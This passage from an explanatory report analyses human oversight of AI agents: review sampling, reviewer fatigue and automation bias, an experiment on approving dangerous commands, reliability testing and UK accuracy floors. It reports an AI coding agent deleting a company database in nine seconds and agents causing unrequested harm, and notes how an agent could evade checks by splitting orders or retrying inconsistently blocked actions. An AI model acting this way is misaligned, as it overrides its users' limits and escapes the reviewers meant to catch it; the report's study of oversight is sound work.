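With a 2 percent sample and a reviewer who recognises half of the harmful actions in it, the chance of catching any given harmful action is 0.02 × 0.5, or 1 percent. If the agents took one harmful action a day, the retailer would need 69 days to have an even chance of catching at least one. A perfect reviewer would raise the daily chance only to 2 percent.

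Sampling works much better for measuring a common error. If 5 percent of the agents' actions are wrong, a sample of 200 will contain about ten errors. A reviewer who recognises them all can estimate the error rate to within about three percentage points. Precision depends mainly on sample size, so 200 reviews would be about as informative even if the agents took 100,000 actions a day. A reviewer who recognises only half the errors will underestimate the rate by half, but will still find at least one error on more than 99 percent of days. The retailer can then correct the cause, but it could not do so in time to prevent a single action that empties a database.

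A program that flags suspicious actions can improve on a random sample. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a single comparison in which sending selected cases to people raised the detection of covert misbehaviour by about 15 percent over blanket oversight. Suppose ten of the retailer's 10,000 actions are harmful, and a program flags 80 percent of those and 1 percent of the rest. A person would then review 108 actions, 100 of them false alarms. If the reviewer again recognises half of the harmful actions they see, the chance of catching any given harmful action would be 40 percent, for about half the work of the random sample. This result depends on the program flagging 80 percent of harmful actions, a rate that is hard to establish for kinds of harm nobody has seen yet.

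### Noticing, understanding and stopping

When a person is on the loop, the agent does not wait for approval, so the person needs enough time to notice a problem, understand its cause, and stop it before the harm becomes irreversible.

A Google Cloud outage on 12 June 2025, though not an AI failure, shows how quickly a fault can spread and how long people can take to stop it. According to Google's report, quoted by Willison (2025), a policy change containing blank fields spread around the world within seconds. It triggered a fault in code that Google had introduced one region at a time but that had not run until then. TechRadar's *We know what caused the recent massive Google Cloud outage* reports that engineers were working on the problem within two minutes and had found the cause within ten. They had a switch to disable the faulty part ready after about 25 minutes and had applied it everywhere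 within 40.

This was a fast response by specialists, yet three quarters of the time passed after they understood the problem. Extra reviewers would have done little to shorten that part. If the retailer's agents went wrong and its staff responded just as quickly, the agents would take more than 800 further actions before anyone stopped them. That may be tolerable if the actions are refunds that the retailer can recover, but not if they are deletions.

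The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, which left nobody time to meet even the first limit. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the outage lasted 30 hours. A delay before deletion, like the one Railway later added to its API, allows time to meet all three limits. Requiring approval beforehand also removes the time pressure, but every action that needs approval joins a queue.

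### Why more agents make it worse

In an August 2026 study from the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, Reid and colleagues call the result oversight saturation. They define it as agent activity overwhelming reviewers' attention, which produces automation bias and reflexive approval of repeated requests. It can happen even when one organisation controls every agent, the simplest level of governance they consider. It can also go unnoticed for a long time, because reviewers may be approving everything unread well before a harmful action comes up for review.

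Suppose each agent sends six cases an hour to a reviewer who can handle 30 an hour. With three agents, the average case takes five minutes, including the wait. With four, it takes ten. A fifth agent brings arrivals up to the reviewer's full capacity, and the queue never settles at a stable length. Each added agent brings the same amount of work but increases the delay by more than the one before.

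Agents that work together also produce messages that a reviewer may need to read to understand a decision. If every agent can message every other, five agents form 10 pairs, ten form 45 and twenty form 190. Few systems use every pair, so the real burden is usually smaller. Even so, review time per case can rise with the number of cases, which lowers μ as λ goes up.

Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum sustainable workload for each reviewer, depending on the level of risk. If the load exceeds it, the organisation should slow the agents down, pause less important ones or add reviewers. They also suggest tracking the age of the queue, the number of approvals per hour and the time spent on each request. A short queue can be a bad sign if it results from people approving requests in three seconds.

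### Can people review only the actions that matter?

Many actions, such as looking up an order, do no harm if they go wrong, so people could review only the consequential ones. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that only 0.8 percent of 998,481 tool calls made by customers' agents appeared irreversible. If the same share applied to the retailer, people would review 80 actions a day instead of 10,000, which would take one person two hours and 40 minutes.

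That share is unlikely to apply to every service. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where people can undo many changes. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer, which a customer-service agent does routinely. A Claude model judged each call in isolation, so the figure also misses harm that builds up over several steps. For example, 10,000 mistaken $5 credits would cost $50,000, even though each one is minor.

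Another test suggests that people may need to review a much larger share of the work. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. Reaching 76 percent reliability required people to review 39.2 percent of one system's work and 29.6 percent of the other's. At two minutes per review, 10,000 tasks a day would need 17 reviewers for the first system and 13 for the second, and about a quarter of the tasks would still fail.

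Selective review also assumes that someone can tell beforehand which actions matter. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk and classify 125 actions by coding agents. Agreement was only moderate (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). The pragmatic reviewer considered 87 actions safe and the cautious one 45, so adopting the cautious standard instead of the pragmatic one would raise the number needing review from 38 to 80. The reviewers were simulated and Turan chose many of the actions because they were hard to judge, so the disagreement may be smaller in ordinary work.

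A model that sorts actions can also make different decisions about the same action. Cursor, whose coding tool uses a model to decide which actions to allow, says that only a small share of actions reach this check, because fixed lists and isolated environments handle many of the rest. In testing, the company looked for actions that the model allowed on some runs and blocked on others, such as one allowed six times out of ten. An agent that kept retrying such an action would probably get it through. Cursor treats these cases as a sign that the model's instructions are unclear, and rewrites the instructions until the results are more consistent.

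Besanson prefers fixed rules for this reason. A rule that requires approval for every order of €50,000 or more gives the same result every time, but an agent can avoid it by splitting a €60,000 order in two unless the rule also adds up related orders. A rule that holds every command to delete a storage volume for approval would have stopped the PocketOS agent, regardless of how the agent identified the volume. Selective review works well for actions like these, which software can recognise from a command or an amount. It is much less useful for catching a chatbot's wrong answer about capital gains tax, which looks like any other answer until somebody checks it.

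## How well do people catch errors when they do review?

The calculations for the retailer assumed that a reviewer recognises half of the harmful actions they see. In a 2026 experiment with a coding agent, people recognised fewer than one in seven. At that rate, reviewers using the retailer's program for flagging suspicious actions would catch about 11 percent of harmful actions instead of 40 percent.

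### One dangerous command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which used to ask its user by default to approve commands before it ran them. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The firm recorded whether the tester approved the dangerous command, which never ran in either case.

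The testers blocked 143 of the commands, or 13.6 percent. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two blocked a command, and the other figures in the table are calculated by subtraction.

| | Automated reviewer blocked | Automated reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
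| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring both a person and the automated reviewer to approve every command would have blocked 943 commands, only six more than the automated reviewer blocked alone. People caught 14.6 percent of the commands that the automated reviewer blocked but only 5.2 percent of those it missed, where a second check would have been most useful.

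People blocked about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests, while the automated reviewer's rate stayed flat. The drop fits approval fatigue, but fatigue can't fully explain the missed commands, because even fresh testers approved about five out of six. Unless Anthropic chose the moment of the test at random, the drop may also be partly because the people who reached 50 requests were the ones who clicked fastest.

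The setting was artificial because the testers were not working on their own projects and a mistake would have had no consequences for them. But they may have been more careful than usual because they knew somebody was evaluating them. Anthropic gives no examples of the commands, so outsiders cannot judge how obvious the danger was. It also does not report how many false alarms there were in this experiment, and a program that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent. Anthropic was studying its own product, and it used the results to justify making the automated reviewer the default for most subscribers from 14 August.

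People did much better in an independent experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants approved or refused each action themselves, some left the decisions to a model, and the rest wrote standing rules ("allow", "ask" or "never") for things like spending money. Yan's counts imply that the people who judged each action blocked about 60 percent of the excessive ones, the model about 54 percent, and the rule-writers about 40 percent. The rule-writers' rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of the people who judged each action, and 14.5 points lower than the model's. The groups were small, so the gap between 60 and 54 percent could easily be chance.

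Several differences could explain why Yan's participants caught 60 percent and Anthropic's testers caught 13.6 percent. Yan's participants made only 18 decisions, the requests described each action in plain language, and more than a third of the actions were wrong, which gave people a reason to keep looking. Anthropic's testers saw one bad command among dozens of ordinary ones, which is closer to what a clerk approving refunds would face.

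Yan's results also cast doubt on whether fewer requests are enough to restore attention. The rule-writers saw an average of 10.9 requests instead of 18, because some actions ran or stopped automatically. Yet a person had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went through in this group.

### What approval rates can show

In everyday use, people approve 97 percent of Claude Code's requests to carry out a single action. Anthropic concludes that many users approve requests by reflex. That may well be true, but the approval rate alone can't establish it, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99 percent of commands if 99 percent were safe.

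The same users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code proposes before starting work. Users may reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach, so this figure doesn't measure how often they catch errors. It does show that people are willing to refuse an agent's proposal when they understand and care about the choice.

Many requests to approve a single command give the user little to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request was uninformative. For example, the command "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the file contains, which even an alert reviewer can't see from the request.

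Anthropic also compared harm in real sessions from May and June 2026, using only those that its safety systems had flagged and that came from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded how severe any harm was in each session and how explicitly the user had requested the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with the automated reviewer.

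The two groups are probably not comparable. The automated reviewer was still optional, so the people who used it may have had different skills, projects and habits. Some of the harm in the manual approval group may also have come from commands that nobody reviewed. By June, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without a request for approval, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any code. The automated reviewer ignores rules that broad.

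The flagging could also create a gap. Suppose each group had 10,000 sessions, six of which involved serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 95 manual sessions and 250 automated ones, including all the harmful ones, the rates of serious harm among flagged sessions would be 6.3 and 2.4 percent, even though the two groups were equally safe. Anthropic does not give the share of all sessions that caused harm, which would be more informative. Randomly assigning users to one mode or the other would be better still.

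### Less oversight, or better-aimed oversight?

Experienced users approve fewer actions one by one. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with more than 40 percent for people with around 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.

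Anthropic sees this as a change of strategy. New users check each step in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 percent of interruptions). Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. If Anthropic's interpretation is right, staff targeted their oversight better because the agent needed less of it.

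The figures are also consistent with less oversight. Someone who approves each action can refuse a bad one when asked, but someone who has switched to automatic approval can stop it only by interrupting. Some of the extra interruptions may therefore replace refusals. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which would need more human input anyway. Among developers who use Anthropic's models in their own products, people were involved in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent on the most complex. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

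The data can't settle the question because they show how often people interrupted, but not whether they did so at the right moments. Two users might each interrupt on 9 percent of turns, one to stop a deletion and the other because the agent was slow. Slowness accounted for 17 percent of interruptions. The comparison also covers different people, since anyone who found the agent unreliable may have given up long before their 750th session.

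### Automation bias, vigilance and skill

Approval fatigue builds up over many requests, but automation bias can affect the first decision of the day. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate 50 breast X-rays with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was right, the radiologists gave the correct rating about 80 percent of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct 20 percent of the time, those with moderate experience 25 percent, and the most experienced 46 percent.

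Experience reduced the bias but did not remove it. A real product would probably be wrong less often than the one in the experiment, so radiologists would get even less practice at disagreeing with it. The same bias may make a clerk who sees "recommended: refund" beside the order record do worse than one who sees only the record.

Loss of vigilance is a problem for people on the loop, who watch a system that rarely fails. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about chemical plants, power stations and aircraft, Bainbridge (1983) cited experiments from 1950 and wrote that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Making operators write down readings does not solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic alarms help, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms stop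 working.

The half-hour limit may not apply to someone who gets a new request every minute, because that person stays busy. It applies better to a supervisor watching on a screen as AI agents issue refunds on their own.

Loss of skill takes longer. Operators who used to run a plant by hand lose practice once their job is to watch the controls, and they take over only when something has gone wrong and the work is harder than usual. They also lack current knowledge of what the plant is doing. Bainbridge notes that manual operators would come in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for the process. She worried that the automated plants of her time were relying on former manual operators, whose skills the next generation would never acquire. The main irony is that a more advanced system can depend more on its human operator, because the designers automate the easy work and leave the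 operator the rest.

Strauch (2017) reviewed the field and found these problems still unresolved. Services that use AI have some advantages over the plants Bainbridge studied. Unlike a pilot in flight, for example, a shop can stop processing refunds for an hour while someone reads the policy.

### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. They claim that supervising agents weakens the skills needed to supervise them ("oversight degrades the overseer"). They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate models on users' approval. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training may reward confident, easily skimmed summaries, which make later reviews even weaker.

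This position paper draws on other research and has no experiment of its own. Its claim combines a temporary loss of attention with a lasting loss of skill. Attention that falls during a session may recover after a night's sleep, and the drop from 17 to 5 percent in Anthropic's experiment is at most evidence of this temporary effect. Showing a lasting loss of skill would require testing people who have worked with AI for months and then work without it.

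In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had started using AI to highlight possible growths in the bowel. Before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of patients. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4 percent of the patients they examined without AI. The study was not randomised, so changes in the patients or the workload may explain part of the fall.

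Even if AI caused all of it, these doctors were using AI as an aid to their own examination, not supervising an agent. Much of the evidence that Mitchell and colleagues cite has the same limitation. One study found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. There is reasonable support for the claim that relying on AI can weaken a skill, but little direct evidence that reviewing an agent's work does so, and the feedback loop therefore remains a hypothesis. Researchers could test it directly by giving clerks the same set of planted errors before and after six months of reviewing an agent, and comparing them with colleagues who spent those months handling refunds themselves.

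Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise, often partway through a plan with many steps. This is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but it doesn't show that people will fail to adapt. The experienced users who interrupt more often may be an early sign that some do.

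### Keeping reviewers alert

Mitchell and colleagues propose six groups of remedies: deliberate friction, better choice of what to review, monitoring of reviewers, training, scheduling, and the design of the reviewer's job. At the returns desk, a clerk might record their own decision before seeing the agent's. The agent might present a finished batch of related actions for review instead of interrupting at every step. Clerks would take enforced breaks, rotate between tasks and regularly handle some returns without AI. Nobody who benefits from an approval would give it, and the shop would stop rewarding clerks for the number of requests they clear.

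Having the clerk record a decision before seeing the agent's suggestion directly counters automation bias, because the clerk cannot rely on a suggestion they have not seen. But the clerk must then decide the whole case, which removes most of the time saved by using an agent. A shop could use this method only for large refunds and a random sample of small ones.

Managers could also plant known errors among the requests to measure how many the clerks catch. A clerk who met two planted errors a day would see 100 in ten working weeks, enough to estimate a catch rate near 50 percent to within about ten points. The shop could then replace the assumed one half with its own figure. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a system's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting the system. Her objection is weaker if clerks know that managers plant some of the errors, and a little distrust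 may be useful in a reviewer. Mitchell and colleagues raise the concern that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that managers may use the data to judge performance.

Bainbridge suggested that operators practise by controlling the plant by hand for a short time each shift, or by using a simulator. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training. An organisation that bought an agent to save on staff is unlikely to have budgeted for that training.

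### Checking a more accurate system

All these remedies assume that an alert reviewer can tell a correct decision from an incorrect one. Bainbridge called it impossible for a person to check a computer's decisions when an organisation installed the computer because it decides better than people do.

Medical diagnosis may be approaching this point. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports a study, published in *Science*, of a system that asks questions and orders tests step by step. On very hard cases from a medical journal, the system found the right diagnosis 83 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for general physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 percent.

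Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) points out that the cases were simulated and that the doctors were not specialists working together. A hospital would normally send its hardest cases to specialists. The study also did not measure whether patients fared better. But researchers outside Microsoft have found similar strengths. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that a team at Harvard Medical School and a Boston hospital tested an OpenAI model on tasks that included real emergency cases, and that the model matched and often outperformed doctors.

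Whether a check improves on such a system depends on two rates. Let a be the system's accuracy, c the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of its right answers that the reviewer changes to wrong ones. Accuracy after review is

a(1 − f) + (1 − a)c

so review raises accuracy only if c / f is greater than a / (1 − a). At 83 percent accuracy, the reviewer has to correct errors at nearly five times the rate at which they spoil right answers. A doctor who corrected 20 percent of the errors and spoiled 5 percent of the right answers would lower accuracy slightly, to about 82 percent. If the doctor spoiled only 2 percent, accuracy would rise to about 85 percent. At 99 percent accuracy, the ratio has to be above 99, so a reviewer who corrects half of the errors can afford to spoil only about one right answer in 200.

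A reviewer who is less accurate than the system can still pass this test. Checking a proposed diagnosis is often easier than finding it, and the reviewer may know something the system does not. A doctor in the room may know that the patient has stopped taking a medicine, and a clerk may know that a delivery firm lost a van that morning. Review adds most when the reviewer has separate information, and least when the reviewer reads the same file as the system with less knowledge.

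People do not always benefit from good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 doctors to work through written cases with or without GPT-4, in addition to their usual resources. Doctors with the model scored 76 percent and those without it 74 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors may have rejected correct suggestions or asked the model poor questions, but the trial did not show which. Bainbridge cites a similar result from 1980, in which a computer aid made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work.

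Accuracy also gives every mistake the same weight, though mistakes are rarely equally harmful. Suppose the retailer's agents get 99 percent of 10,000 refunds right, and reviewers catch half of the 100 errors but wrongly hold up 2 percent of the 9,900 correct refunds. Mistakes would rise from 100 to 248. If each wrong refund costs $54.04 and each delay costs $5, the reviewers still save about $1,700, or about $5 for each of the 333 hours the reviews take. If the 100 errors were deletions of live databases, the same reviewers would be well worth paying.

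Anthropic makes a similar exception for high-stakes changes to live systems, which it still advises people to review themselves despite the results of its experiment. The experiment measured only testers' reviews, and a tester facing the sixtieth request of a session has a different task from someone checking one database migration, knowing what it could destroy.

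## How can a system that varies be tested and approved for use?

If reviewers miss many of a system's mistakes, an organisation needs to know before launch how often the system makes mistakes. A single passed test cannot show this if the system varies between runs, so the organisation has to measure the error rate over many cases.

### What a passed test shows

One passed test is weak evidence that an agent is reliable, since an agent that gets a task right only half the time has an even chance of passing. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, one pass rules out only success rates below 5 percent. Even an agent that succeeds in 90 percent of runs has only about a 43 percent chance of succeeding in all of eight independent runs (0.9⁸).

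A system that passes every test can still have a failure rate above zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate. So 300 trials without a failure support a claim that the system fails less than 1 percent of the time, and 300,000 support a claim of less than 1 in 100,000. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n, so the 1 percent claim would then need about 470 trials. If a person takes two minutes to mark each result, marking 300 trials takes ten hours and marking 300,000 takes about six years of working time.

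A system that gets 190 of 200 test cases right scores 95 percent, with a margin of error of about three percentage points either way (1.96 × √(0.95 × 0.05 / 200)). Halving that margin takes four times as many cases.

These formulas assume that the cases are independent and resemble real use. If the shop runs 30 refund requests ten times each, it gets 300 results but learns little about how the system would handle a different kind of request. Repeated runs measure how much the system varies on one case, but the shop needs new cases to learn how well the system copes with the range of customers.

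### Measuring reliability separately from success

Older benchmarks mostly ignored variation. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites as examples SWE-bench, in which agents fix reported software faults, and WebArena, in which they use websites. Both scored a single attempt at each task. Yao and colleagues (2024) were an exception. They measured whether an agent succeeded in all of k attempts at a task, and later researchers have built on that measure.

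Rabanser and colleagues, whose tests of 15 models showed only modest consistency, divide reliability into four parts:

- **Consistency:** whether repeated runs give the same result, by similar steps and at similar cost.
- **Robustness:** accuracy when tools fail, data formats change or users rephrase requests, divided by accuracy under normal conditions.
- **Predictability:** how well an agent's stated confidence matches its success.
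- **Safety:** how often an agent breaks a rule, and how serious the breaches are.

One measure of predictability is 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where c is the agent's confidence between 0 and 1, and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Suppose an agent succeeds on 70 percent of tasks and always reports 70 percent confidence. Its confidence is right on average, but nobody can use it to tell which results to check, and the agent scores 0.79. An agent with the same success rate that reports 95 percent confidence on its successes and 30 percent on its failures scores 0.97.

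The overall reliability score averages the first three parts. The researchers report safety separately because an average could hide an agent that behaves well 99 percent of the time and does catastrophic harm in the other 1 percent.

Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only slightly. Reliability gains were moderate on customer-service tasks and almost absent on general-assistant tasks. Newer models were better at estimating their average success, but not consistently better at identifying which tasks they had got wrong. On the customer-service tasks, most models' confidence was no guide to which answers were correct, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. With most of these models, a shop that sent an agent's low-confidence refunds to a clerk would have been choosing refunds more or less at random.

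Two agents with 90 percent accuracy can differ greatly in reliability. One may always fail on the same kind of request, which the service provider can route elsewhere, while the other may fail on any kind. One objection is that reliability will improve as models do, since an agent that is always right is also always consistent. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for perfect agents but point out that current ones are far from perfect.

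The study had only 26 customer-service tasks, so a score near 95 percent has a margin of error of about eight points. It also relied on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to judge safety breaches. It did not cover what happens after a failure. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds measures for this, including how long people take to detect and repair a fault and how often reverting to the earlier version succeeds.

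### Reference cases and how to mark them

Banks send suspicious-activity reports to the authorities when they suspect money laundering. InfoQ's *Engineering Around Non-Determinism* (November 2026) describes a system in which AI drafts these reports and people remain in the loop. InfoQ's *Engineering on Shifting Ground* lists it as a capstone project from QCon's AI engineering programme, so it illustrates a design but is not evidence of results at a working bank.

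A team testing such a system needs reference cases, which are past or invented cases with agreed answers. Experts decide whether each alert deserves a report and which facts the report must contain. It helps if two experts mark the same cases separately, because if they disagree on one case in ten, a score of 95 percent means little. Mistakes in the answers can also distort the score. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24, and accuracy was much higher on the clean set.

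The team also has to define what counts as a pass. *Can AI spot AML red flags?* (Randall, 2026) reports a test of 14 models on 79 money-laundering investigations. The models made the same decision as human analysts in 65 percent of attempts, but only 28 percent of attempts also produced an accurate record that a bank could defend. By this stricter standard, the best model passed 43 percent. With 79 cases, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points, so the order of the top five models, which scored between 33 and 43 percent, is uncertain. The average pass rate fell to 13 percent on cases with ten or more counterparties. Bretton AI, which ran the test, sells AI services to banks.

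All the models failed the same 24 of the 79 cases, so a vote among them would not have corrected those failures. For 11 of the models, at least 70 percent of the wrong decisions came from poor judgement rather than wrong data.

That result limits what the InfoQ design can achieve by grounding its drafts in a knowledge graph, a database of facts and the links between them, such as who controls which account. A program can check the amounts and dates in a draft against such a database, but it cannot determine whether the pattern is suspicious. Format checks reveal even less. In a project that Microsoft (2026) describes, a model produced files that other software could read but that did not reliably contain the required content.

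Judging a report's reasoning takes an expert or another model, and the InfoQ design uses two layers of automated judges. A model acting as judge makes errors of its own. Suppose it passes 95 percent of good drafts and 30 percent of bad ones. If 95 percent of the drafts are good, it will pass about 92 percent. If only 85 percent are good, it will pass about 85 percent, so a real difference of ten points looks like one of six or seven. Marking more drafts does not remove this distortion. The team can correct for it by having experts mark a sample of the same drafts:

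true share of good drafts = (share the judge passed − b) / (a − b)

where a is the share of good drafts that the judge passes and b is the share of bad ones. The correction fails if the judge's error rates change, for instance because a new version of the drafting model writes more persuasive mistakes.

### Release, monitoring and rollback

A release gate is a step in the build pipeline that blocks a new version unless its scores reach set thresholds. The InfoQ design combines gates with regression tests, which rerun the reference cases after each change to check whether anything got worse. A single new failure may be due to chance, so the gate has to compare failure rates.

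Engineers who are used to unreliable tests may rerun a failed approval test, and a system that falls short of the standard can then pass by chance. If the pass mark is 95 percent on 200 cases, a system that is really 94 percent accurate has about a one in three chance of passing. If the team reruns the test with fresh cases after each failure, the system has an 87 percent chance of passing within five attempts without any improvement.

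InfoQ presents the design's aim as "zero-hallucination compliance", meaning reports with no invented facts. No finite test can establish that. If testers found no invented facts in 3,000 drafts, they could conclude, at best, that fewer than about one in 1,000 drafts contains one.

A new version that passes the gate goes into limited release. The UK government's *Governing AI-Enabled Public Services at Scale* (2026), an operating model for public bodies, sets out a staged release for new versions of high-risk systems, from 5 percent of use to 25 percent and then 100, with a switch to turn them off. For the retailer whose agents take 10,000 actions a day, 5 percent is 500 actions. A fault that affects one action in 1,000 has a 39 percent chance of appearing on the first day and 95 percent within six days, and someone still has to recognise it when it appears. A limited release that lasts one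 afternoon would probably miss it.

The team continues monitoring after full release to catch drift. It needs to mark about 380 live cases to have an 80 percent chance of noticing that accuracy has fallen from 95 to 92 percent, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. At 20 cases a day, that takes 19 days.

Rollback means restoring the previous version, and the team should decide in advance who can order it and what result will trigger it. It works only if the previous version still exists, which a bank that rents its model cannot assume. Rollback also cannot retract a report that the bank has already filed.

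### The accuracy floors in the UK operating model

The accuracy floors in the operating model (version 1.0, May 2026) are best read as a draft proposal. The document describes its seven basic commitments as mandatory and allows departments to relax the floors only with a governance board's approval. But the government page that links to it, the UK government's *AI Technology Enablement*, carries a notice saying that the page is an alpha version, "not an official GOV.UK page", and for use only in developing future content.

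The document sorts services into four risk tiers:

| Tier | Examples | Minimum accuracy | Maximum unsupported claims | If the supplier changes the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, low | Internal lookups | 70% | 10% | Notify the owner |
| R2, medium | Drafting assistants, non-binding guidance | 85% | 5% | Rerun tests and check for bias |
| R3, high | Sorting benefit claims, advice with real consequences | 92% | 2% | Pause, revalidate and update the public record |
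| R4, critical | Decisions with legal or safety consequences, vulnerable people | 95% | 1% | Halt the service until revalidation and sign-off |

It also sets a minimum rate for refusing unsafe or out-of-scope requests and a maximum gap in accuracy between protected groups. At R4, a system must refuse correctly at least 98 percent of the time, and the accuracy gap may not exceed three percentage points.

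The document gives no sample size. At R4 it requires a confidence interval alongside the accuracy score, but it does not specify whether the score or the lower end of the interval must reach 95 percent. A system that scores 95 percent on 200 cases would pass if the requirement applies to the score but fail if it applies to the lower end, which is about 92 percent.

To show with 95 percent confidence that a system meets an R4 floor, a team would need roughly these numbers of cases:

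| R4 floor | Cases needed if there are no errors | Cases needed for an 80% chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 95% accuracy | 59 | 630, if true accuracy is 97% |
| No more than 1% unsupported claims | 299 | 2,000, if the true rate is 0.5% |
| 98% correct refusals | 149 | 1,000, if the true rate is 99% |

The last column is more realistic, since few systems make no errors. A system whose true accuracy is only just above the floor needs far more test cases. For example, showing that a system with 96 percent true accuracy meets a 95 percent floor takes about 2,700 cases.

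The limit on differences between groups is harder to check. Even if two groups get equally accurate results, the team needs about 400 cases from each to measure the gap to within three points. A random sample would need 20,000 cases to include 400 from a group that makes up 2 percent of users, so the team would have to seek out cases from that group.

The 1 percent limit is also ambiguous because it could apply to individual claims or to whole documents, which can contain many claims. If a report makes 30 factual claims and each has an independent 1 percent chance of being unsupported, 26 percent of such reports will contain at least one unsupported claim. For suspicious-activity reports, a limit on the share of reports with any unsupported claims would be more useful.

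A service can meet the floors and still be unacceptable. At 95 percent accuracy, a system that decides 10,000 cases gets 500 wrong, and cases in this tier have legal and safety consequences. None of the floors covers consistency, so the grant model that decided borderline applications by chance could meet them all.

The rule on supplier changes is the strictest part of the operating model. It has a statistical basis, since results from the old model are weak evidence about the new one. But following it means marking cases again, which takes about 333 hours for 2,000 cases if an expert needs ten minutes per case. Halting an R4 service also leaves vulnerable people waiting unless staff can take over. The document is not entirely consistent about the lower tiers. Its table requires an R1 service only to notify the owner, but the text below makes a pause the default for any service after a supplier's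 change.

The rule depends on suppliers announcing changes, and it would not have caught Anthropic's faults of 2025, when only the software around the model changed. *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, a British framework for the public sector, separates evaluating the model from testing the whole system, including its data flows and connections to other software. A department that reran only the model's evaluation would miss a fault elsewhere in the system.

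The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit*, published on 8 September 2026, is one of the frameworks behind the operating model. It warns that AI systems change during their lifetime, so there is no "final version" to validate against. It suggests reassessing risks after model updates and monitoring live services continuously.

### What testing cannot settle

Some failures are too rare to measure. Rabanser and colleagues note that SIL 4, the strictest level in a widely used industrial safety standard, requires the probability of a dangerous failure to be below 1 in 100,000. A team relying on tests alone would need 300,000 trials without such a failure, and would have to repeat them after every significant change. Rare failures can also cause most of the harm, because most of an agent's errors are trivial but a few, such as deleting a database, are serious.

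A system may also fail in conditions that its tests did not cover. A shop's AI refund agent might pass 10,000 tests based on last year's requests and then mishandle a product recall. The shop can test the agent on an invented recall, but only if someone thinks of that scenario.

Average failure rates are almost useless for predicting what happens under attack. A sentence that tricks the agent into making a payment might turn up once in a million ordinary messages, but an attacker who has found it will send it every time. Security testers therefore search for the worst input instead of sampling typical ones. If they find nothing, that shows how hard they looked but doesn't measure how likely an attack is to succeed.

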